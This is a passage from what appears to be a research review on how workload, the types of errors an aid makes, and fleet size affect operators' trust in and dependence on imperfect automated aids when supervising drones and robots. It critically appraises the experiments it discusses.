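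They also trusted the warning system less, although it was equally reliable in both conditions. Checking and trust fell together, so a busy operator who stops checking an aid need not think highly of it. Complacency is usually explained differently, as people no longer checking an aid because they have come to trust it. In one of the two experiments, the statistics were consistent with harder tracking lowering trust and lower trust reducing how often people looked at the aid, but the other experiment did not reproduce this. The order could also be the reverse, since people who seldom look at an aid may get a poor impression of what it does.

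Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, tried to reproduce these effects with 40 participants, and told half of them that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The marker in the tracking task moved at twice the frequency in the harder condition. This time the harder task did not clearly change how long people looked at the gauges, and it did not change trust overall.

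The most likely reason is that the load hardly changed. On a workload scale from 6 to 126, participants rated the harder condition 51.7 on average and the easier one 49.8. Sato and colleagues suggest that their version of tracking mainly required more hand movement, which may not take much attention. One gaze measure did change, with participants who were looking at the gauges more likely to turn back to the tracking task in the harder condition.

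The evidence for the claim about trust is weaker than the title suggests. In the group threatened with a repeat, ratings of the aid's performance rose from 45.2 under low load to 48.5 under high load. In the other group, they fell from 46.3 to 42.8. The data were 4.6 times as likely if load affected the two groups differently as they were if it didn't, which is moderate support for a difference. For the rise in the threatened group alone, the ratio was only 1.9.

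The gaze data are also limited as evidence of complacency because the aid never missed a malfunction. In each 20-minute block, it gave 14 correct warnings and 6 false alarms, so its 70% reliability was the share of its alerts that were correct. A participant who ignored the gauges until the red light came on would have missed no malfunctions, so looking at them less would have been sensible. The experiment could not show how much this would have harmed detection if the aid had started to miss malfunctions.

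People may also look at the aid less under load because they give a harder task higher priority. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* by giving each participant a tracking target. One group had to beat their practice performance by a set margin, while the other could fall short of theirs by the same margin. The researchers expected load to lower trust mainly in the group with the demanding target, since that group would neglect the aid most. Instead, load lowered trust only in the group with the relaxed target. The shift in priorities therefore does not explain the drop in trust, at least not in the way they had supposed.

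*Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024) tested another kind of load, interruptions, and reports that their number affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. Interruptions probably resemble the work of operating several drones more closely than a joystick task does, and a study that relied on trust questionnaires could easily miss their effect.

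In the preprint *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) studied how monitoring changes with experience. They had 75 people do the tracking and gauge tasks over three sessions, again with a 70% reliable warning system. Participants' trust in the system's performance rose from session to session, and they looked at the gauges less. This resembles the learned carelessness that Parasuraman and Manzey described, but Sato and colleagues suggest that experience helps people match their trust to what the system can do. The results fit both interpretations, and choosing between them would require knowing whether participants looked at the gauges too much at first.

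How people look may matter as well as how long. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed eye movements from an experiment by Sato's group. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next display a person will look at from the current one:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here *p(i)* is the share of glances at display *i*, and *p(j|i)* is the chance that the next glance goes from *i* to *j*. Entropy would be 0 for someone who always moved from tracking to gauges to fuel and back, and 1 for someone equally likely to move to either of the other two displays. People who trusted the system's performance more had higher entropy, meaning they scanned in a less orderly way. People often use a fixed scan to make sure nothing goes unwatched for long, and trust may make them relax it. But this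 is a correlation, and a disorderly scan can be adequate if it is frequent enough.

All these studies measure trust by asking people. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who compared several trust measures in a study of 17 US military aviators, begin by noting that it is unclear how well stated trust matches actual use of automation. Eye tracking and missed failures are closer measures of operators' dependence.

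Nearly all these experiments also compare only two levels of load, so nobody can tell from them whether monitoring declines steadily as work is added or stays about the same up to some point and then drops. A designer deciding whether to give an operator a fifth drone would need to know which pattern holds.

### Whether missed failures prove complacency

Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person monitoring several displays can look at only one at a time, so even an optimal observer will miss some events. To show complacency, a researcher must show that the person looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

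The idea of an optimal observer comes from studies of people watching dials. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an early study by John Senders, in which five people watched six dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. People looked more often at the faster pointers. In theory, an observer can reconstruct a signal by sampling it at twice its highest frequency, so if a pointer makes at most one full swing every 20 seconds, the observer needs to look at it every 10 seconds.

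If a malfunction shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and a person looks at the gauge every 15 seconds, they will catch two-thirds of malfunctions, assuming they recognise every one they see. If they look every 30 seconds, they will catch one-third, about the same as the people whose software had constant reliability in the 1993 study. A rate of 33% would therefore reflect complacency only if 30 seconds was too long between looks, which depends on how much the person's other tasks would have suffered if they had looked sooner.

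Moray and Inagaki's objection is strong against the comparison between one task and three. Someone who also has tracking and fuel to manage *should* look at the gauges less often, so some of the drop in detection may have been good management. The objection is weaker against the comparison between constant and changing reliability. An optimal observer might have watched the changing software closely because it was often poor, but would have watched the constant low-reliability software most closely of all, because it was always poor. People monitored that software badly. The objection also can't explain why people missed failures on the superimposed gauges, where looking was not the problem.

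Dekker and Hollnagel object more broadly in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that replaces an explanation. An investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, and then cite the missed warning as evidence of his complacency. No observation could disprove such an account, and people can stretch it to cover almost any accident.

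Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to this criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, arguing that experiments can measure such concepts and test predictions from them. The monitoring experiments support that reply. For example, the attention account would have been hard to defend if people had missed just as many malfunctions when they had only the gauges to watch. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism does apply to investigators who infer complacency from an accident alone. But the experiments show that people with other work miss more of a steady aid's failures, whether or not this is called complacency.

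Moray and Inagaki's standard is harder to apply to target aids than to gauges, because no single measure determines how often to look at a camera feed, as a pointer's speed does for a gauge. One limit is how long the ground stays in view. If a drone's camera covers 300 metres of road and the drone flies along it at 20 metres a second, a parked truck is visible for 15 seconds. An operator with four such feeds would have to look at each at least once every 15 seconds, which allows less than 4 seconds a feed. That may be enough to read a gauge, but an operator could still miss a camouflaged truck in a cluttered image. A missed truck might therefore mean that the operator neglected the feed, looked without taking it in, or had too little time to find anything.

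## Simulated flights that vary both workload and the aid's type of error

In the monitoring experiments, most of the harm came when an aid missed something and nobody was looking. But most alerting systems give more false alarms than misses. The 2005 drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues compared both kinds of error under low and high workload.

The 39 student pilots each flew one drone and watched its system gauges for failures. One group had a perfect alarm, another had one prone to false alarms, a third had one prone to misses, and the last had none. Pilots with an imperfect alarm knew which way it tended to err but not how often. Each pilot faced ten failures, some while only keeping the drone on its route (low workload) and others while using the camera to inspect a target (high workload). Pilots had 30 seconds to report a failure before the screen flashed red to show they had missed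 it.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
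| Gaze on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on camera image, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

The delay in the fifth row runs from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots with no alarm.

At low workload, every group caught every failure and the groups with alarms responded faster, so even a poor alarm was useful. At high workload, pilots without an alarm still caught 92% of failures, so pilots could inspect a target and monitor the gauges. Pilots with an imperfect alarm did much worse than those without one.

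### Slow responses to doubted alerts

Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alert. They took about 7 more seconds to respond, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking that the failure was real. Pilots with the perfect alarm responded almost as soon as they looked. Together, the two delays used up 23 of the 30 seconds allowed, so pilots who hesitated a little longer would have missed the failure.

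This is the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people slow to respond to true ones. It was small at low workload, when these pilots responded less than a second later than those with the perfect alarm. At high workload, answering an alert meant interrupting an inspection, and pilots who doubted the alert delayed their response. They doubted the alarm more than its record justified, since nine of its twelve alerts were true.

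High workload therefore made false alarms harmful because pilots delayed acting on true alerts, not because they accepted the alarm's output without checking. An operator busy with one drone's camera might similarly put off looking at an alert from another drone, and lose a truck that the aid had correctly found. However, Wickens and colleagues report only how pilots responded to real failures, so we don't know how often they accepted false alarms.

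The miss-prone alarm seems to have done harm in a different way. When it sounded, busy pilots looked at the gauges within 4 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect alarm, so most of the failures they overlooked were probably ones the alarm had missed. If five of the ten failures came at high workload and the alarm missed two of those five, a pilot who caught only the other three would score 60%, close to the group's actual 58%. If that is what happened, busy pilots relied on the alarm's silence even though they knew it was prone to misses.

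They had been more careful at low workload, when they looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did. This left less time for the camera image, and they found 61% of the camouflaged targets, compared with 89% for pilots with no alarm. The differences between groups in target detection were only marginally significant, however. If the attention account is right, the extra watching should have stopped when pilots became busy, but the gaze percentages cover only low workload.

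The evidence that workload changed the effect of the alarm is strong, but the evidence for the finer comparisons is weaker. Judging from the statistics, Wickens and colleagues analysed only about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight in each group. The difference between 42% and 58% was significant (p = 0.04), but apparently only on a one-sided test. Pilots with no alarm responded at 11.5 seconds on average but first looked at 19 seconds, presumably because the two averages cover different sets of failures. If so, the 7-second check is also uncertain, because it is the difference between an average response time and an average first-look time.

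A gauge is also easier to check than a camera image. All the pilots caught every failure when they weren't busy, so looking at the gauges was apparently enough. Someone who looks at a murky image may still be unsure what it shows and accept the aid's wrong label. We can use results from a system-health alarm to learn whether busy operators look, but not how well they would judge a target after looking.

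### Why false alarms can also reduce reliance

Dixon and Wickens had already varied the reliability and threshold of the gauge alarm in two earlier drone simulations. More misses made pilots worse at their other tasks, and more false alarms made them slower to deal with system failures. This broadly fits Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance. False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, but the experiments were too small to establish this.

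Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore gave 32 students many more aid failures. The students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for values outside a range that changed on every trial. The value left this range on half of the 80 trials. Both imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials and made 32 errors each, but one made only false alarms and the other only misses.

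The first alarm always sounded when it should, so students could have ignored the gauge until then. Yet even before any alert, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect alarm or none, apparently because they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. They may have done this because false alarms are more noticeable than misses and make people distrust the whole system. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect alarm.

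Students also agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They reported a failure on only 8% of trials when the same alarm was correctly silent, so the false alerts seem to have misled them. With the miss-prone alarm, they agreed with only 5% of the misses. A false-alarm-prone aid can therefore make people slow to accept good alerts and still lead them to accept bad ones, especially when the information is hard to check.

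The students had the same two tasks throughout, so the experiment shows how people respond to different errors but not whether a heavier load changes those responses. They also saw after every trial whether their answer was right. Few drone operators would get such quick feedback, so most might take longer to learn which type of error their aid tends to make.

### When false alarms do little harm

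False alarms do not always make performance worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a tracking task while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that might come too close. Twelve pilots had an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve had one with four false alarms for every miss. Both alerts were right about 75% of the time.

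Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms were much better at telling dangerous aircraft from safe ones, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89 for the other group. They also tracked better, probably because they could rely more on the alert's silence. Doubt slowed their responses by up to about a second, but only when tracking was easy. Making tracking harder nearly doubled tracking errors in both experiments but did not make pilots clearly worse at detecting conflicts.

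These results seem to contradict the drone simulation, where false alarms did the most harm when pilots were busy. The difference probably arose because delayed responses did less harm in this experiment. The traffic display was close to the tracking task, so a pilot could check an alert with a short glance, while the drone pilots had to interrupt their camera work. Aircraft paths also became clearer over time, so a slightly later response could be more accurate. The quality of the alerts does not explain the difference, because about 70% were true in this experiment and 75% in the drone simulation.

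This suggests that the harm done by a target aid's false alarms depends on how much work it takes to check them. Showing a close-up of each flagged object beside the operator's current image might reduce that harm. But Wickens and Colcombe compared separate experiments with different pilots, and they could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy. They also warn against applying the result where dangerous events are so rare that most alerts are false.

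### Gunners who also controlled a robot

An experiment with a simulated target aid suggests that people may respond to the same errors in opposite ways. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students act as a tank's gunner while operating a ground robot and answering questions. The aid indicated the direction of enemy targets with icons on the screen and vibrations on a belt.

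Students did three robot tasks for about 15 minutes each: watching the robot's video, watching the video and also examining still images, and driving the robot with a joystick. Their average workload ratings were 61, 70 and 78, respectively. Every task used one robot, so the rise came from the work required, not from the number of vehicles.

Each run contained ten enemy targets. One version of the aid found all ten but gave eight false alarms, while the other found only two but gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence described both as 60% reliable because they also counted the times the aid correctly gave no alert.

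Before the simulation, students filled in a questionnaire on attentional control, which is the ability to concentrate and to switch between tasks. The table shows the share of enemy targets they found as gunners.

| Aid and student's attentional control | Watching video | Examining images too | Driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms, low control (5 students) | 82% | 66% | 72% |
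| Prone to false alarms, high control (7 students) | 74% | 47% | 59% |
| Prone to misses, low control (7 students) | 60% | 49% | 40% |
| Prone to misses, high control (5 students) | 62% | 60% | 64% |

When the aid gave false alarms, students with high attentional control found fewer targets than students with low attentional control, who followed the alerts more readily. This aid flagged every target, and gunners with a perfect aid had found more than 80% of targets in an earlier experiment, so the students with high control must have ignored many correct alerts. With the miss-prone aid, students with high control did better than those with low control because they kept searching for themselves. This interaction between error type and attentional control was statistically significant.

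The figures for students with low control and the miss-prone aid come closest to showing that load increases dependence. As the robot task became harder, the share of targets they found fell from 60% to 40%. If they found both targets that the aid announced, the share they found of the other eight fell from half to a quarter. Chen and Terrence suggest that these students relied more on the aid as their work increased, and that those with high control did not.

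However, with only 12 students using the miss-prone aid, the statistics did not confirm this. The experiment also had no unaided group. In earlier work by Chen and Joyner, gunners without an aid also found fewer targets as their robot work became harder. Students with low control might therefore have done worse because the robot left them less attention for searching, not because they depended more on the aid.

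The high-control and low-control groups seemed to use the aid differently, but students' trust ratings did not differ clearly between the groups. Averaging over all operators could also hide the problem, because a heavier load may lead some to ignore correct alerts and others to stop searching for targets the aid has missed.

### How reliable an aid must be to help

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it is better than no aid. The benefit disappeared at about 70% reliability, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so an aid at 60% might still help and one at 80% might not.

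They also found that reliability affected performance more under high workload, and took this to mean that people depend more on an aid when they are busy. The 2005 simulation shows the same pattern, but suggests there may also be another cause. Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts lost time because they doubted it. Reliability can matter more under high workload both because people check less and because they lose more time on the checks they do make.

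The threshold also depends on how well people would do alone. In the 2005 simulation, busy pilots with no alarm caught 92% of failures, so a 60% reliable alarm could add little. The same reliability might help on a harder task. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) tested this in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, using a drone simulation with an aid for a very difficult search for military targets. A 60% reliable aid improved performance. But when the aid was prone to false alarms, telling people to prioritize the aided task made the combined performance of person and aid worse.

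The aids described as 60% reliable also differed. In the 2005 simulation, 75% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were correct, compared with only 56% in the experiments by Dixon and colleagues and by Chen and Terrence. A designer therefore could not use 70% reliability as a pass mark without also knowing which errors the aid makes and how well operators perform without it.

### Recent drone experiments on types of error

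If people react more strongly to false alarms simply because they notice them more, making misses equally noticeable should reduce the difference. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. The two kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts, but people still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

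This suggests that false alarms are not inherently worse for trust. Operators might lose as much trust over missed targets if they discovered the misses as quickly. This does not rule out Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms reduced reliance. Their students also accepted correct silences more often from the false-alarm-prone aid than from the miss-prone one (92% against 82%), but the evidence for reduced reliance came from comparing tracking with that of students who had a perfect aid. Jackson and colleagues did not compare levels of workload, so their results do not show whether busy people would behave the same way.

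When people monitor more than one drone, an unreliable aid may also affect how they use a good one. In the master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. An unreliable drone reduced both their trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it. Foroughi and colleagues inferred similar system-wide trust from gaze, but in Jackson's study it also affected what people did. Adding a drone with a poor aid could therefore give an operator more to do while making them depend less on the aids for the other drones.

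## Experiments that change the number of vehicles

In Jackson's thesis, an unreliable aid on one drone changed how people used the other drone, but everyone had two drones. Researchers have to compare fleets of different sizes to find out whether a third or fourth drone makes operators depend more on their aids. Many have compared fleet sizes, mostly to learn how many vehicles one person can handle. They usually measured workload and performance, and few gave people an aid that could be wrong.

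### Fleet size and event rate

Adding vehicles usually adds work, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose each drone sends the operator six recommendations in ten minutes. An operator with two drones gets 12, and an operator with four gets 24. If the operator with four drones accepts a larger share of the wrong recommendations, the cause could be the number of drones or the number of recommendations.

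An experimenter could instead hold the total at 24 recommendations and divide them among two drones or four. Any difference would then come from the number of drones, but it might be small, since much of the work is handling the recommendations. A better experiment would have four conditions, with each fleet receiving 12 recommendations in one session and 24 in another. This would separate the effect of the event rate (12 versus 24 recommendations for the same fleet) from the effect of fleet size (two versus four drones at the same total).

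Adding vehicles increases task load even when the number of events stays fixed. With two more drones, the operator has two more pictures to search, even if nothing appears in them, and two more vehicles to keep track of. The operator may also have to fit more images on the same screen.

An aid that makes more recommendations also makes more errors, so researchers need to compare the share of wrong advice that people accept rather than the number of errors.

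Some researchers treat fleet size and task load as the same thing. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025), a desktop simulation of crews who share several remotely piloted aircraft, sets task load by the number of aircraft. That makes sense for choosing a crew size, but it cannot show how an extra aircraft would affect operators if it added no events.

### Whether people caught wrong advice

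*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) reports the earliest of these experiments, in which 12 people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They worked manually, under management by consent and under management by exception. Some had an aid that was always correct and others had one that was correct 95% of the time, but none knew in advance which they had. The researchers recorded how often people caught the aid's wrong recommendations, which is the most suitable measure used in these experiments.

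Their main finding was that people performed better at one level of automation, management by consent, than under manual control or management by exception. *Teammates Instead of Tools* says this is partly because people who have only a veto lose track of what the system is doing until it is too late. Ruff and colleagues did not list a failure to catch wrong advice with larger fleets among their main findings, but their experiment was too small to rule it out. If half the participants had the imperfect aid, only six people saw any errors, and such an aid makes about one error in 20 recommendations.

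The US Air Force Research Laboratory later tested a target aid with different numbers of video feeds. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) had 18 employees at an Air Force base watch one, two or four simulated feeds for five minutes at a time. Each feed showed 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with an open tailgate. Six people searched unaided. The other two groups of six had an aid that drew the corners of a box around suspected targets. On each feed, the better aid marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles, while the poorer one marked six targets and five other vehicles.

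| Share of targets found | One feed | Two feeds | Four feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.5% |
| Poorer aid | 97.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Better aid | 97.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% |

Average workload ratings rose from 11 with one feed to 23 with two and 56 with four. People found fewer targets as feeds were added, with or without an aid. Neither aid significantly changed workload or the share of targets found.

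The false marks are more informative about compliance. People made very few false identifications, regardless of the aid or the number of feeds. With four feeds, the poorer aid marked 20 harmless vehicles in five minutes, so accepting its marks without checking would have produced many. People were apparently still checking the marks or ignoring them, even when their workload ratings were about five times as high.

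Reliance is harder to judge, because Carretta and colleagues did not report results for marked and unmarked targets separately. With four feeds, the better aid marked 36 of the 40 targets, and people found 36.5 on average. They could have found all 36 marked targets and almost none of the other four, which would suggest extreme reliance, or missed both kinds at the same rate, which would suggest none.

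The poorer aid marked 24 of the 40 targets, and people using it found 35.8 on average, so they must have found at least 11.8 of the 16 unmarked targets, or 74%. They were therefore still searching for unmarked targets, though perhaps less carefully than people with no aid, who found 91% of all targets.

These results come from an easy task. People found about 95% of the targets without the aid and had no messages to answer or routes to approve. The aid also saved them little effort, because they had to scan every feed to see its marks. A busier operator looking for camouflaged targets might behave differently. The number of targets rose from 10 to 40 as feeds were added, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of event rate.

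Another experiment in the same report came closer to separating them. Twenty-four people watched one, two or four real drone videos for a minute at a time, with no aid and never more than one target. They found about 75% of the targets however many videos they watched. Their average number of false alarms rose roughly in proportion to the number of videos, from 1.4 with one to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four, so they were no more likely to raise a false alarm on any one video.

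Because false alarms can rise with the number of feeds even without an aid, researchers need an unaided group at each fleet size.

Smaller videos may also make checks less accurate. In a third experiment, 16 people watched one or four videos at two sizes. Size did not significantly affect false alarms with one video, but with four, people averaged 3.3 false alarms on the small videos and 1.9 on the large ones. If a control station shrinks every video to make room for another drone, the operator may make more mistakes even without skipping any checks.

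### From one drone to two

Adding a second drone often doubles the work. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), 24 pilots flew simulated missions with one and two drones. Each drone had its own workstation, where the pilot flew to ten locations and reported what was there, watched the ground for other targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. Pilots did worse on all three tasks with two drones. An autopilot reduced this decline, and so did presenting some of the information by sound.

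Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) extended this work with 36 licensed pilots in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Audible alerts helped pilots monitor the systems and complete their missions, and an autopilot also helped them find targets. The researchers concluded that reliable automation reduces workload and helps pilots handle other tasks.

This is a benefit of dependence, because a pilot who can trust an alarm to catch system failures has more time for the camera. But because the automation was reliable, the experiment did not show what happens when pilots with two drones depend on an alarm that fails. The later simulation with 60% reliable alarms showed how much such alarms could harm busy pilots' performance, but each pilot had only one drone. Combining the two designs would have tested whether a second drone made that harm worse.

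In a 2010 experiment, eight two-person teams each supervised one to four aircraft. Each aircraft came with one target to find and one system failure to report, so the number of events rose in proportion to the number of aircraft. The teams found every target and reported every failure, so the experiment could not show whether extra aircraft affected detection. The person managing the flights reported more workload with more aircraft, but the person operating the cameras did not report a significant increase. The experiment included automatic failure warnings but did not use them to test people with wrong advice.

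### What cadets neglected with five drones

The Air Force Academy experiment described at the beginning used the same simulator as an unpublished 2003 study by Draper and colleagues, which compared two drones with four. According to Nelson and colleagues, the earlier study found significant differences only when the number of drones interacted with other variables, so they compared three drones with five.

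The 24 cadets correctly identified 92% of the enemy tanks with either number of drones, but they did worse on other tasks when they had five. They took 11.9 seconds on average to respond to unidentified aircraft, up from 8.5 seconds, and correctly handled 71% of the status-light warnings, down from 91%. They also made about two more mistakes on average when recalling the symbols on the map. Workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 7.0.

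The cadets seem to have kept up their work on the tank images by neglecting lower-priority tasks, such as the status lights. A researcher who looked only at tank identification would have concluded that adding two drones did not hurt performance.

The rerouting task could have provided direct evidence about dependence. The instructions said exactly which suggested routes to reject, so the researchers could have counted how often cadets accepted a bad one. The simulator recorded more than 70 measures, but they reported only the average time cadets took to accept or reject a suggestion, which rose from 6.1 seconds with three drones to 7.7 with five.

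The longer decision times are weak evidence against careless acceptance, because people who stop checking should decide faster. But the average probably includes the time before a cadet turned to the suggestion, so it could rise even if cadets spent less time checking. Checking a route also took more work with five drones, because the cadet had to look for crossings with four other routes instead of two. Extra vehicles can therefore make each check harder without adding any recommendations.

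### Four and eight robots with the same number of targets

The US Army Research Laboratory compared fleet sizes while holding the number of events constant. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) had 30 people search a simulated area with four ground robots in one session and eight in another. Each session had ten armed insurgents, ten roadside bombs and six events that required a robot to change its route. One group planned the new routes themselves, while the other accepted or modified routes proposed by a software agent called RoboLeader. Neither group had a target aid.

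On average, people found about 15 of the 20 targets with four robots but only 12 with eight. Their average score on five questions about things like where the robots had searched fell from 2.4 to 1.3, and their workload ratings rose from 64 to 69.

This differs from the Air Force experiment with real videos, where extra feeds did not reduce the share of targets found, possibly because the robots' videos appeared as thumbnails that participants had to click to enlarge before they could identify a target. Each extra robot therefore added a feed to open while participants were also managing routes, so their work increased even though the number of events stayed the same.

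How often people enlarged a thumbnail gives some indication of how they inspected the feeds. They enlarged thumbnails more often with eight robots than with four, but people with RoboLeader enlarged fewer overall and showed a smaller increase. Chen and colleagues described this as complacency.

There are several reasons to doubt that description. People with RoboLeader found about as many targets as the other group, and enlarging more thumbnails was not significantly associated with finding more targets. The RoboLeader group also finished about 13% sooner, which gave them less time to inspect the feeds. RoboLeader did not search for targets, so people who left a feed unopened were not relying on it to search that feed. The three-part definition of complacency also requires that their behaviour visibly harmed performance.

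Still, help with route planning seems to have changed how people did another task, and the difference between the groups grew as the number of vehicles increased. If a route-planning aid can have this effect, a target aid might have a larger one, because it gives people a reason to leave feeds unopened. The experiment did not vary the quality of RoboLeader's routes or report how often people accepted bad ones, so it did not test dependence on wrong advice.

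*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Chen, Barnes and Kenny, describes a later RoboLeader experiment that did include wrong advice but gave every participant four robots. The agent's recommendations were either 60% or 90% reliable, and some versions were prone to false alarms and others to misses. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Neither RoboLeader experiment varied both fleet size and the agent's errors, so they don't show whether errors do more harm in a larger fleet.

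Other RoboLeader experiments compared levels of assistance, not fleet sizes. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013), people found more targets and reported less workload with partial or full automation than with manual control. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) also found lower workload with RoboLeader. These results make it plausible, but do not show, that an agent would help someone manage a larger fleet.

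### Larger fleets that depend on automation from the start

Operators can monitor many more vehicles when software tells them where to look. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, studied this with five experienced military drone operators whose only task was to monitor the aircraft's condition and position. At first, the operators checked each drone's readings against a paper checklist, one drone at a time. Each check took 5 minutes, and operators with five drones could not imagine managing a sixth.

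The researchers then put the readings for all the drones on one screen and added indicators for normal, borderline and faulty values. Checking a drone now took 2 minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds. Both times stayed about the same when the fleet grew from five drones to ten.

Doubling the fleet seemed to have almost no effect on performance when operators relied on indicators for much of the monitoring. An operator who needs 2 minutes to check one drone but notices a fault in 5 seconds is probably responding to an indicator. If an indicator failed to show a fault, an operator checking the drones in turn might take up to 20 minutes to reach the faulty one with ten drones, compared with 10 minutes with five. The published results do not include a test of this.

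The new display's indicators for system readings did not help operators notice sooner that a drone was off its route, a problem that had no indicator. Operators had initially taken about 3 minutes to notice it. The same five people took part in each stage, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of their success with ten drones. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could monitor up to 15 drones but manage the missions and cameras of only three.

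In a case like this, operators have to depend on automation from the start, rather than gradually as their workload grows. Designers add it so that one person can handle the fleet. Operators interviewed for a paper covered by Aerospace America expected this, saying they would not be able to monitor several vehicles at once and would need more automation for routine work so they could handle emergencies. Their expectation is reasonable, but interviews do not show whether they would notice when the automation was wrong.

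### Fleet size, workload and awareness in recent studies

Recent evidence on how much fleet size matters is mixed. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested five military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots assigned tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven, and were occasionally told to look at a particular one. Eye tracking measured how long they took to find it on the map.

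The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots kept track of drones less well once they had more than two. The evidence is weak because none of the differences was statistically significant and the time with four drones was close to the time with two. The researchers also added drones as the session went on, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results.

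When the pilots looked at the wrong drone first, it was often one they had recently dealt with. An operator who confuses two drones might check a target label against the wrong image, and a larger fleet offers more opportunities for this mistake. The experiment could not test this because it had no target aid.

In a 2025 study, Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet of highly automated delivery drones over a city. The number of drones had only a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands seemed to matter more. This is consistent with the distinction between vehicle count and task load, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about the work. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* also found that workload was associated with the demands of the situation, but it did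 not compare fleet sizes.

### How many studies measured dependence

The table compares the human-subject experiments that varied the number of vehicles or video feeds. "Unclear" means the published account does not settle the point.

| Experiment | Vehicles or feeds | Aid | Aid's reliability | Did events rise with vehicles? | Was acceptance of wrong advice measured at each size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
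| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | 1, 2, 4 | Recommendations during target search | 95% or 100% correct | Unclear | Yes, as detection of wrong advice |
| Wickens and colleagues, 2003 | 1, 2 | Sound display or autopilot | Not varied | Yes | No |
| Draper and colleagues, 2003 | 2, 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2004 | 3, 5 | Suggested routes | Not reported | Unclear | No, only decision time reported |
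| Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005 | 1, 2 | Audible alerts or autopilot | Reliable | Yes | No |
| Carretta and colleagues, 2009, real video | 1, 2, 4 | None | None | No | No |
| Carretta and colleagues, 2009, simulated video | 1, 2, 4 | Marks on possible targets | Marked 60% or 90% of targets | Yes | Partly, through total false alarms |
| Two-person teams, 2010 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Failure warnings | Not varied | Yes | No |
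| Chen and colleagues, 2010 | 4, 8 | Suggested routes, no target aid | Not varied | No | No |
| Porat and colleagues, 2016 | 5, 10 | Health indicators | Not varied | Unclear | No |
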